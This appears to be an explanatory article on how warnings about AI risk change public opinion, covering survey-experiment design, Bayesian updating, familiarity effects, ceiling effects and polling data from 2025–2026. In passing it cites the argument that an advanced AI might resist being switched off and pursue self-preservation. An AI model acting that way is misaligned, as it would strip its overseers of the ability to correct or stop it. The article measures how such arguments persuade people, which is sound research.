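# Who Changes Their Mind About AI Risk: How Information Affects the Unconcerned and the Already Worried

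## What it means for AI risk information to move people

Warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) range from lost jobs to existential risk, which means human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. Public opinion researchers study how these warnings affect the people who hear them. Some people become more worried, many stay about as worried as they were, and a few may become less worried, depending largely on what they thought beforehand. Before seeing a message, the unconcerned report little worry about AI, whether from indifference, unfamiliarity or a considered view, while the already worried report high concern. Few experiments have tested AI risk messages, so researchers often base their expectations on older work on other political issues, and those expectations may not hold for AI.

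### How a survey experiment works

The basic tool is the survey experiment. Suppose a researcher recruits 1,000 adults and asks which party they support, how much they have heard about AI, and how worried they are about it. A computer then randomly assigns 500 of them to a treatment group, which reads a message such as a short article arguing that people could lose control of advanced AI. The other 500 form a control group, which reads something unrelated or nothing. Everyone then answers the same outcome question, such as how worried they are about AI on a scale from 1 to 5. The treatment effect is the difference between the two groups' average answers, so if the treatment group averages 3.4 and the control group 3.1, the effect is 0.3 points.

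Random assignment makes the subtraction meaningful. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the article at the same time, so the researcher needs an estimate of what the readers would have answered had they not read it. The control group can provide that estimate because chance alone decides who reads, so the two groups should resemble each other in age, politics and temperament, apart from random differences. The result is still only an average. An effect of 0.3 could mean that every reader moved a little, or that three readers in ten moved a full point and the other seven did not move at all.

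To find out whose views changed, researchers look for moderators, which are characteristics, such as party or familiarity with AI, along which a message's effect may differ. They measure these before the message, because a question about worry asked afterward would partly record the message's own effect. They then estimate the treatment effect separately in each group, and the difference between the two estimates is the interaction. If an article adds 0.5 points among people who know little about AI and 0.1 among people who know a lot, the interaction is 0.4 points and the effect is heterogeneous, meaning that it differs between kinds of people. Interactions carry more sampling error than average effects from the same survey. Even a large sample can't show that party itself causes a difference in response, because party isn't randomly assigned, and Republicans and Democrats also differ in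 age, religion and much else.

*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports an experiment on how people in the United States and Britain react to political outreach that runs through AI, including whether their reaction depends on how much risk they see in AI. On one outcome, the coefficient for AI-mediated outreach was −0.61 and its interaction with risk perception was −0.14, with an interval from −0.24 to −0.04. The negative reaction was therefore stronger by 0.14 for each unit increase in perceived risk. The experiment did not test warnings about AI, so it only illustrates the arithmetic of an interaction.

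A before-and-after survey is a weaker design because it has no control group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on an audience at Harvard University that heard a talk and a two-sided conversation about AI existential risk. The median estimate of the probability of existential risk, if AI development goes ahead unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. The event probably changed minds. But without a comparison audience that heard a talk about something else, we can't tell how much of the 20-point increase came from the arguments and how much came from thinking about the question twice or sensing which answer the organisers hoped for. The audience had also chosen to attend.

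The lack of a control group matters more when the question is who changed their mind. People who give an unusually low first answer do so partly by chance, so they tend to give a higher one when asked again, even if nothing has happened in between. In a before-and-after survey, this rise looks like persuasion of the unconcerned. An experiment removes it by subtracting the change in the control group, where the same rise occurs.

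### One average, three patterns

Suppose a population is split equally between the unconcerned, who average 2.0 on the five-point worry scale, and the already worried, who average 4.0, a gap of 2.0 points. If a message then raises the population's average by 0.3 points, at least three quite different changes could account for the rise.

| Pattern | Effect on the unconcerned | Effect on the already worried | Average effect | Interaction (worried minus unconcerned) | Gap afterwards |
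|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Converging | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.3 | −0.4 | 1.6 |
| Polarizing | −0.1 | +0.7 | +0.3 | +0.8 | 2.8 |

A researcher who published only the average would describe all three the same way. Polarizing here means that the gap widens between groups that already disagreed. The polarizing example in the table also includes a small backfire, which is a movement away from the message's position, but the gap can widen without one. For example, effects of 0.1 on the unconcerned and 0.5 on the already worried would widen it even though both groups moved toward the message's position.

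For someone who wants to inform the public, the difference is practical. Informing usually means reaching people who do not yet know or believe something, and in the converging case the message does that. In the polarizing case the same message adds worry mostly where there was plenty already and leaves the unconcerned slightly further off than before. A campaign in search of volunteers might be content with that. A public agency would have reason to withdraw the message. (Whether people ought to be more worried is a separate matter, which no treatment effect can settle.)

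Real populations don't divide into the equal groups assumed for convenience. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The average effect weights each group by its share of the population, so with one quarter unconcerned and three quarters worried, the uniform pattern still averages 0.3, but the converging pattern falls to 0.2 and the polarizing pattern rises to 0.5. An organisation that tested three such messages and kept the one with the largest average effect would choose the polarizing message.

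### Four things that pass for low concern

Dividing people into the unconcerned and the already worried is a simplification, particularly of the unconcerned. Researchers and journalists often treat low concern, unfamiliarity, dismissal and low salience as the same thing.

Low concern means a low answer to a question about worry, whatever the reason for it. In the Quinnipiac survey, the people with low concern are the 14% who were "not so concerned" and the 11% who were "not concerned at all". Who counts as having low concern also depends on the question. The Pew Research Center, a large American polling organisation, regularly asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Somebody who picks "equally" may be very worried and very hopeful at once. In a 2025 Pew survey, 15% of Americans rated both the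 risks and the benefits of AI for society as high.

Unfamiliarity means knowing little about AI, and it often leaves people with no opinion. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), 23% of people who did not use AI were "not sure" about its impact in February and March 2026, against 5% of heavy users. But non-users were also more likely to be negative about it (46% against 34%), so people with little experience of AI are not necessarily relaxed about it. The sample had only 195 non-users, and non-use is a rough proxy for unfamiliarity, since some people avoid AI because of what they have read about it.

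The dismissive are unconcerned people who actively reject the claim that AI is a serious risk. Their number is hard to estimate. Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, and *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 22% saw a very small risk or none that AI could destroy humanity. This probably overstates the share who are dismissive, because a person can choose "very small" without having thought much about the matter. In the same poll, 26% considered the warnings from AI company leaders to be marketing. That seems closer to active rejection, but a person can distrust the companies and still fear the technology.

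Salience is also distinct, and refers to where AI ranks among a person's priorities. Shortly before the November 2026 midterm elections, Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that voters' top concerns were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran. Nearly three quarters of the public worried about human survival that autumn, but other issues ranked higher. In a conversation hosted by the magazine The Argument, Kobe Yank-Jacobs wondered what would make AI risk more salient, and feared it would take a crisis.

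These distinctions affect how to interpret an experiment. An article about loss of control may be new to an unfamiliar reader, while a dismissive reader may have already heard the argument and rejected it. A reader who considers AI a low priority may agree with the whole article, but their answer to a question about worry will hardly change. If the article makes AI a higher priority for them, a researcher who asked only about worry will miss that change.

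### Where Americans started from in 2025 and 2026

Overall concern about AI in Pew's surveys has barely changed in three years, but two age groups have moved in opposite directions. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited in June 2026, while 37% were equally concerned and excited and 9% were more excited. The share who were more concerned jumped from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since. Between 2023 and 2026, it rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

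Concern among Republicans and Democrats shifted in a similar way. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, November 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, in which 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021, but their share had fallen nine points since 2023, while the Democratic share had risen from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025.

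Other pollsters asked different questions in 2026, and on some of them found a wide partisan gap, with Democrats more worried. YouGov asked about the pace of AI in the spring (YouGov, 2026) and about the seriousness of its risks in September (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) interviewed 2,140 adults in late September, and Labow (2026) presented the results in October in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. The party figures for the Politico poll come from The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

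| Source | Interviews | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and Bishop (Pew) | June 2025 | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% |
| YouGov | May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
| The Express Tribune (Politico poll) | 13–15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) |
| YouGov | 18–21 September 2026 | AI risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |
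| Labow (AP-NORC) | 24–28 September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |

The rows do not form a single trend, because the polls measure different things and group people differently. The growth in the gap between the last two columns, from 1 point to 22, therefore can't be read as a change over time. Pew asks about the balance of concern and excitement. The September YouGov figure includes only people who chose "very serious", so it measures intensity, while the Politico figure includes everyone from "moderate" upwards. AP-NORC counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it, YouGov reports independents separately (45% of them called the risks very serious), and the Politico poll sorts people by their 2024 vote.

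The two questions about speed come closest to a fair comparison. The gap between Republicans and Democrats on those questions grew from 5 points in spring to 22 in September, mostly because the Republican figure was 12 points lower. Sampling error alone does not explain a 22-point gap, since AP-NORC (2026) reports margins of 4.7 points for Republicans and 4.3 for Democrats. But the pollster and wording also changed between the two polls, which could account for some of the increase.

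YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* provides firmer evidence that a gap has opened, because it compares one pollster's results over time. Between 2023 and a later poll, the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. A similar gap may be opening in general opinion of AI. Axios (2026) reported that 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats had become more positive about AI over the past year.

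On other questions, the parties still agree. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, and Labow found similar shares in both parties. Landymore noted that the 17% in the Politico poll who thought it "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity were split evenly between Harris and Trump voters. But Harris voters were more likely than Trump voters to favour a pause in development (58% to 44%). Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes Politico's interpretation that many people, especially Trump voters, also want to keep a lead over China.

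Party is therefore a poor substitute for concern. In the September YouGov poll, 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious and 47% of Democrats did not. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes psychological research, found no statistically significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI, and its full model explained only 8% of the variation between people. An experimenter who labels Republicans "unconcerned" and Democrats "worried" will misclassify much of the sample, and may attribute to party a difference that is due to prior belief. It is safer to ask people how worried they are before showing them anything.

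The date of an experiment also matters. The September polls followed news that an Anthropic researcher had resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that President Trump argued against one. A control group recruited in such a month has already heard warnings and rebuttals, so the treatment effect measures what one more message adds.

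## How prior belief and familiarity limit the size of a change

How much another message about AI risk should change someone's mind depends on what they already believed. Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability, gives the size of the change for a person who weighs evidence consistently. Hardly anyone calculates this when answering a survey, but the theorem is a useful baseline because under it people with different starting beliefs can change by very different amounts, even if none of them is biased or stubborn.

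### Equal evidence, unequal changes

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 50% is odds of 1 to 1 and 90% is odds of 9 to 1. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) defines this as the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Learning the evidence multiplies the odds by that ratio:

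odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

If a piece of news is twice as likely to appear when the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe is true as when it is false, its likelihood ratio is 2. Someone who gave the claim a probability of 5% before the news had odds of 1 to 19. Doubling those odds gives 2 to 19, which is a probability of 2/21, or about 9.5%. The same calculation for people who start at 50% and 90% gives the other two rows.

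| Probability before | Odds before | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 2 to 19 | 9.5% | +4.5 points |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 66.7% | +16.7 points |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 18 to 1 | 94.7% | +4.7 points |

All three people saw the same news and gave it the same weight, but the one in the middle moved more than three times as far in percentage points as either of the others. With a ratio of 2, the largest possible change is about 17 points, for someone who starts at 41%. A researcher who divided this sample by prior belief would find that the effect differed between groups and might look for a psychological cause that isn't there. The limits of the answer scale can further shrink the measured change for people who are already worried.

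People seem to move in the right direction but not far enough. In *Learning Together Slowly*, Hill (2017) found that people learn political facts as "cautious Bayesians", updating about 73% as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. If similar caution shrank a likelihood ratio of 2 to about 1.7, the person at 50% would stop near 62%. Hill could measure the shortfall because experimenters can check political facts. Nobody can check the probability of an AI catastrophe in the same way, so nobody can say how far a warning should move a perfectly rational reader.

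Readers can also disagree about the likelihood ratio. Someone who thinks clever people can make a good case for anything expects to come across persuasive warnings about AI whether or not AI is dangerous. For that reader the ratio is close to 1, so a warning barely changes their belief.

### Loosely held beliefs and familiar arguments

The odds formula has no term for how firmly a person holds the starting probability. An example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why this matters. One person watches 1,000 random draws from an urn of red and black balls, sees red 750 times, and reasonably puts the chance of red at 75%. A second person watches only four draws, sees red three times, and also says 75%. Both then see ten more draws, all black. If each recalculates the share of red draws, the first person's estimate falls to 74% and the second's to 21%.

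One person may put the risk from AI at 30% because a survey required a number, and another may give the same answer after years of following the debate. Statisticians would say that the second person's prior has more weight, so the first person should move further when new information arrives. Coppock (2016) found a similar pattern across 20 experiments on political issues, in which people appeared to take a weighted average of their prior beliefs and the new information.

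Whether an argument is new to someone matters separately from how firmly they already hold their view. A person who has heard that an advanced AI might resist being switched off, and has already allowed for it, learns almost nothing from hearing it again. The likelihood ratio of the second hearing is about 1, however strong the argument was the first time. People who know a subject well tend to have both firmer views and fewer arguments left to hear, but the two effects can be separated by looking at experts who meet a new argument. If experts usually keep their views only because they have heard everything, a new argument should shift their views.

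*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* comes close to testing that case. Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Many knew little about AI safety, and 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend towards the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Each person was randomly assigned either one of three warnings about technology or a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but by too little to distinguish from chance. The result suggests that experts on AI can have settled views even about arguments they don't know. It's weak evidence, though, because only 87 people, spread over four texts, got past the reading, and the study could have missed an effect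 of ordinary size.

Larger experiments on other subjects do find that people change their views more on things they know less about. *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?* (Broockman and Kalla, 2023) tested 291 messages on 113,742 people during the 2020 presidential campaign and found that voters were easier to persuade about the candidates they knew less about.

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured familiarity directly, before the treatment. Participants used an AI model to help them write a story about their own lives after a policy failure. In an experiment on cuts to science funding, 488 of the 1,007 participants rated their familiarity with the subject as 1 or 2 on a seven-point scale. Among them, the exercise raised support for funding by 0.32 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely answers vary) compared with reading an expert-written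 story, and by 0.21 compared with writing about something unrelated. Among everyone else, both effects were close to zero.

In a second experiment, on protecting satellites from cyberattack, people less familiar with the topic again changed their attitudes more, but the difference was statistically clear only in the comparison with the group that wrote about something unrelated. Both more and less familiar people changed their minds, and the average effect on attitudes was much larger than for science funding, at 0.54 and 0.67 standard deviations against the two comparison groups. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that views about satellites were less settled, since the news had covered science funding about 30 times as much over the previous two years. They didn't vary how settled people's views were, so some other difference between the two topics may be responsible. AI risk probably resembled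 satellites in this respect a few years ago, but after the news coverage of autumn 2026 it may be closer to science funding.

### A talk at Harvard

The closest look at familiarity with AI risk itself comes from the Harvard event on 11 March 2026, described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spent about 13 minutes presenting the book's case that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments gathered from colleagues and people in AI safety. One was that large language models may be better able to understand human goals because they learn from human data. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

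About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered an anonymous survey both before and after. They estimated the probability of existential risk by choosing one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%. Counting each answer as the midpoint of its range, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose by 20 points, which exaggerates the change because a median of ranges can only jump from one midpoint to the next. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range twice, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. For a single person, going from 50.5% to 56.9% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3.

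The movement depended heavily on how much people said they had already heard about the arguments.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

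The remaining attendee had heard nothing about the subject. The share who moved up was a third lower among people who had heard "a moderate amount" than among those who had heard "a little", but the mean change was only slightly smaller, so fewer of the moderately familiar moved but those who did moved further. The −4 for experts comes from two people out of ten, each of whom dropped by about one range. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have found more merit in the counterarguments than other people did. That is possible, but two people are too few to support much of an explanation.

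The weight of prior beliefs and the novelty of the information could each produce this gradient. A thirteen-minute talk on the case for extinction risk can't have contained much that was new to someone who had already heard a great deal about it. Self-reported confidence in the estimates rose most among people with a little familiarity, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole sample. If newcomers left with firmer beliefs as well as higher estimates, a second talk should move them less.

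In this audience, more and less familiar people began the evening with similar risk estimates, so the newcomers cannot be treated as the unconcerned group. By the end, the less familiar had become more worried than the more familiar (a correlation of −0.25 between familiarity and estimated risk). People's first estimates did not significantly predict who would shift, but prior belief may still have had an effect. With 89 people and wide answer ranges, the survey could easily have missed a moderate one. Bayes' theorem also predicts the largest changes somewhere in the middle of the scale, a pattern that a test for a steady rise or fall would miss.

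In other samples, familiarity and concern go together. Among the machine learning specialists whom Field surveyed, 41% of those less familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable) agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 15% of those who knew the concept well or fairly well. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Concern may also lead to familiarity, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Either way, if an experiment on a sample like this found larger effects among unfamiliar participants, the experimenter could not tell whether they changed their views more because the argument was new to them or because they were less concerned to begin with.

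It is harder to judge how much of the Harvard gradient is real. The attendees chose to be there, and their mean estimate was high from the start. For comparison, AI researchers averaged 16.2% in 2023 on a similar question that did not assume development goes ahead unimpeded. Newcomers who attend such an event are probably more curious and open than most people who know little about AI, so the 12-point change likely overstates how much the same arguments would move someone who had not sought them out.

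Social pressure to give a higher number may also explain the gradient. Anonymity reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it, and if self-described experts felt less of it than newcomers, their answers would have risen less even if both groups were equally persuaded. Random variation is a less likely explanation, because it would have lowered some newcomers' answers, and none of the 15 gave a lower number.

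The timing of the familiarity question is a more serious weakness. Attendees reported only after the event how much they had heard "before today". Those whose views had changed a lot might underestimate what they had known, and those whose views had not changed might overestimate it. Either error would create a link between low familiarity and large changes, even if actual familiarity made no difference.

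Soares also had a stake in the result. He wrote the book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and a finding that such talks persuade newcomers suits his organisation. The study reports the experts' downward movement and most of these limitations, but without a control group, readers have to rely more than usual on the researchers' judgement.

### Blog readers in 2016

Ten years earlier, an experiment with a far larger sample seemed to find that familiarity made no difference. In Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander asked for volunteers, particularly people who knew nothing about AI risk or thought it was stupid. About three thousand readers took part. According to Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, each read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their birth date. Four argued that AI is dangerous,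 and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a computer simulation. For his main question, Alexander had readers rate their overall concern about AI risk from 1 to 10. About half of them answered it both before and after reading.

Concern rose by 0.5 points on average. The four AI essays did significantly better than the placebo but did not differ significantly from one another. About two thirds of the effect remained a month later. The Harvard study has no comparable figure because its participants answered questions only on the night. The 38% of readers with "a little familiarity" became 0.8 points more concerned. Given the smaller group, Alexander didn't consider that very different from 0.5, and he concluded that the essays worked about equally well whether or not readers already knew the subject.

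Alexander's own rounded figures suggest that the less familiar readers moved more than twice as far as everybody else. The average rise of 0.5 includes both groups, so if the 38% who were less familiar rose by 0.8, the other 62% must have risen by only about 0.3. Alexander gave no margin of error for the comparison, but with about 1,000 people in the smaller group, a gap of that size is hard to attribute to chance.

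The link between familiarity and change in Alexander's data could still have a cause other than persuasion. Alexander had a placebo group, but he did not subtract its change when he compared readers by familiarity. One reader who went through the published data counted about 50% of placebo readers as "persuaded", compared with 62–64% for each of the AI essays. Readers who knew little about AI risk also tended to consider it less important (a correlation of 0.47), so more of them started low on the scale, where second answers tend to drift upwards anyway. At Harvard the familiarity groups started at the same level, so this drift should have affected them about equally.

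The two audiences also meant different things by familiarity. At least 60% of the blog's readers knew the AI risk debate fairly well, and only about 2% had never heard of it. A blog reader who claimed "a little familiarity" in 2016 may have read several posts on the subject, while at Harvard in 2026 the same answer could mean a few news stories. If people at both ends of the scale had already seen the main arguments, a difference between them would be harder to find. The Harvard audience also had only one person who had heard nothing about AI risk.

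The messages and the measures differed too. Essay readers couldn't get a reply to doubts that occurred to them partway through, and 30% of participants did not finish their essay. Soares could answer objections as Kestin and the audience raised them, which may have helped newcomers more than people who already knew the answers. Probability and concern are also different measures, since someone can raise their estimate of extinction from 50% to 70% without feeling more concerned. Several blog readers complained that they didn't know what the numbers on Alexander's scale meant. Most of Harvard's middle ranges were 20 points wide, so a small change across a boundary registered as a large shift.

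The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions do, since in both, people who knew less changed their views more. Alexander's study is the better test of whether the arguments persuade anyone because it is larger and has a placebo group, but neither study isolates the effect of familiarity. A study of warnings about AI would do this much better if it used a version of Ashkinaze and colleagues' design, measuring familiarity first and comparing the familiar and unfamiliar groups with separate controls.

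People unfamiliar with AI risk don't always move much, however. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll of Americans, who presumably knew less about the subject on average than either of the other audiences, although the poll didn't measure this. Reading one short argument raised their average estimate of the probability of extinction or disempowerment by about 1.3 points. About 20% moved up, 15% moved down and 65% gave the same answer. Part of the contrast with Harvard is arithmetic, because the median starting estimate was 11%, and a likelihood ratio of 1.3 would raise that to only about 14%.

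The rest probably reflects how little a few sentences can change people's minds. A control argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, performed much like several of the real arguments. In an earlier round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and three times as many people moved down as up. Harvard's newcomers also heard counterarguments, but they heard Soares reply to each one, and none of them moved down.

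## Why the already worried can look unmoved

A warning can make worried people more worried without changing their survey answers. Someone who has already chosen "extremely concerned" can't choose a higher answer after reading an alarming article. This is called a ceiling effect: when many people start at or near the highest answer, the measured change is smaller than the real one. Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods*, describe it as a "bunching" that makes a measure insensitive to changes in what it is supposed to measure.

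### Equal pushes, unequal gains

Suppose a five-point scale records people's underlying concern accurately up to 5 and records anything higher as 5. Suppose also that a message raises everyone's underlying concern by one point.

In the less worried group, half the people start at 2 and half at 3. Each person moves up one point, so the average rises from 2.5 to 3.5. In the more worried group, 70% start at 5 and 30% at 4, for an average of 4.7. They also move up one point each, but the survey still records those who started at 5 as 5, so the measured average rises by only 0.3, to 5.0.

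The experimenter sees the gap between the groups shrink from 2.2 points to 1.5, an interaction of 0.7 points. The scale accounts for that entire 0.7-point difference, even though the message appears to have worked mainly on the less worried.

The measured gain in the worried group would also be 0.3 if the message had raised their concern by two points, or if it had done nothing to the 70% who started at 5, because the 0.3 comes only from the people who started at 4. A ceiling can hide a real interaction as well as create a false one, and Šimkovic and Träuble's simulations of experiments with two factors include cases where a real interaction is hidden.

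Health researchers have a rule of thumb for identifying a ceiling effect. *A Thai version of the Michigan hand questionnaire (Thai MHQ)*, which tests a questionnaire for hand patients, counts a ceiling as present if more than 15% of patients have the highest possible score. A survey can have fewer than 15% of people at the top score overall but far more than 15% among the already worried, because sorting people by prior worry puts most of the top scores in one group.

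### Two questions put to the Harvard audience

The Harvard audience had very little room to move towards stronger agreement on one question and plenty on another. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 73% strongly agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Another 20% agreed less strongly. Afterwards, 85% strongly agreed and 11% agreed less strongly. Strong agreement thus rose by 12 points out of a possible 27. In a sample of 89, that is about 11 more people out of a possible 24.

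The probability question left much more room for answers to rise, with three ranges above the median starting answer. Anyone who compared only medians would conclude that the event had a large effect on estimated risk and none on priorities, since the median answer to the priority question was "strongly agree" both times.

People reach the top of the scale sooner on the priority question than on the probability question because they can want governments to work on preventing a catastrophe without thinking it likely. At least 36% of the audience agreed with the statement beforehand while putting the probability below 40%. Once people strongly agree, their answers look the same whether they think the risk is 20% or 90%.

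Agreement could have risen further in a different audience asked the same question. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the statement in a 2024 survey, as did 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. A ceiling effect also probably does not explain why familiar attendees moved less than newcomers on the probability question, because the groups began with similar estimates.

### Three causes of a flat response

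When a message doesn't change the answers of people who are already worried, they may have started at the top of the scale, or the message may have told them nothing new. It may also be that further reasons to worry no longer make them more worried. Someone who already expects AI to kill everyone may be no more frightened after learning of a second way it could happen.

An experimenter could separate these causes by giving some already worried people the original message and others an argument they haven't heard, then measuring both groups' concern on a scale with more room to show an increase.

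| Cause of the flat response | Original message, more room | New argument, more room |
|---|---|---|
| No room on the original scale | Concern rises | Concern rises |
| No new information | No change | Concern rises |
| Saturated concern | No change | No change |

The new argument would have to be strong enough to persuade less worried people. Otherwise, a lack of change among the already worried might only mean that the argument was weak. The experimenter should also ask participants beforehand which arguments they already know.

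Ashkinaze and colleagues did part of this check when their personalised stories barely changed attitudes to science funding. On whether science benefits "people like me", 27.6% of those who wrote about funding cuts gave the highest answer, compared with 27.4% of those who wrote about something unrelated. If the stories had raised support, some people just below the highest answer should have moved up to it. On the other question, about the research budget, fewer than 1% gave the highest answer and the effect was still small, so the small effects were not due to a lack of room to increase.

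A language model then classified participants' written comments. In the science funding experiment, 13.7% of comments indicated that the person had a settled view or already knew about the issue, compared with 6.5% in the satellite experiment. This fits the idea that views on science funding were harder to change. But the classification combined "I already knew this" with "my mind was made up", so it can't distinguish a lack of new information from saturation.

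### How much room AI questions leave

Few studies of AI attitudes test for ceiling effects, although some mention them as a possible explanation. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans to rate 16 concerns about AI from 0 to 4. Half saw a one-sentence definition of each concern, and the rest also saw a longer description with examples. *Study Report*, by Travis M., reports that concern averaged only 0.14 points higher in the group that saw the longer descriptions, a difference that was not statistically significant. He suggests that people may already have been too concerned for the descriptions to add much, may have had stable views, or may have based their concern on values as much as on facts.

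A lack of new information seems more likely than a ceiling effect to explain why the already worried look unmoved, since both groups read the definitions and 74% of participants claimed at least moderate knowledge of AI. The ceiling is probably not the main reason because the median participant's average rating was 2.63, more than a point below the maximum of 4, even if some people rated particular risks at 4.

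Questions about society tend to leave less room for reported concern to rise than questions about individuals. In the same survey, 55% chose one of the two highest answers when asked how concerned they were about AI's effects on society, compared with 35% when asked about its effects on their own lives. *AI Topline 1* (2026) reports that in a survey of 2,519 American adults from the same month, 48.6% considered AI very or extremely risky for society and 34.7% considered it so for the average American. An experimenter could leave more room by asking about personal risk, but a message about human extinction might not change those answers much.

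Polls designed to find consensus often leave the least room for support to rise. In *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. A message that convinced every voter could add only 12 points among Democrats and 17 among Republicans. That difference would not show which party is easier to persuade.

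A ceiling effect cannot explain every null result. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether headlines about existential risk make people care less about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants already rated the immediate risks as more likely than the existential ones, so a ceiling might have hidden some increase in concern about the immediate risks. But distraction would have lowered that concern, and the study found no consistent fall even though there was plenty of room for one.

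### Interactions that depend on the scale

Whether two groups respond differently can depend on the units the researcher uses to measure the response, and a ceiling is an extreme case of this problem. Suppose 40% of the unconcerned and 90% of the already worried agree that AI development should slow down, and a message raises both figures.

| Group | Before | After | Change in points | Odds multiplied by |
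|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconcerned | 40% | 50% | +10 | 1.5 |
| Already worried, smaller rise | 90% | 93.1% | +3.1 | 1.5 |
| Already worried, larger rise | 90% | 95% | +5 | 2.1 |

With the smaller rise, the message seems to affect the unconcerned three times as much in percentage points. On a log-odds scale, which uses the logarithm of the odds, the interaction disappears because the message multiplies both groups' odds by 1.5. With the larger rise, the unconcerned still gain more percentage points, but the interaction reverses on the log-odds scale, where the worried move further. A change of one percentage point is larger in log-odds near 0% or 100% than near 50%.

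Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call an interaction "removable" if a change of scale can make it disappear. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) demonstrates this with 1,000 simulated observations, in which taking the logarithm of the outcome makes a significant interaction disappear.

The right scale depends on the question. Berrington de González and Cox discuss a study in which smoking multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 21.7, asbestos exposure by 10.2, and the two together by 43.1. The joint figure is far below the 221 expected from multiplying the separate risks, but somewhat above the 30.9 expected from adding the extra risks to the baseline. The researchers wanted to know whether workers exposed to asbestos needed special help to stop smoking. Adding was more useful for this because it tracks the number of extra cancers. Likewise, a campaign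 that wants to know how many people a message will win over should count percentage points, while a psychologist testing whether worried people resist new information should also check the log-odds.

If a message makes everyone in one group more worried and everyone in the other less worried, changing the assumed distances between answers can't remove the interaction. But if some people in a group become more worried and others less, those distances can determine whether the group's average rises or falls. In principle, almost any result from an ordered scale can therefore be reversed.

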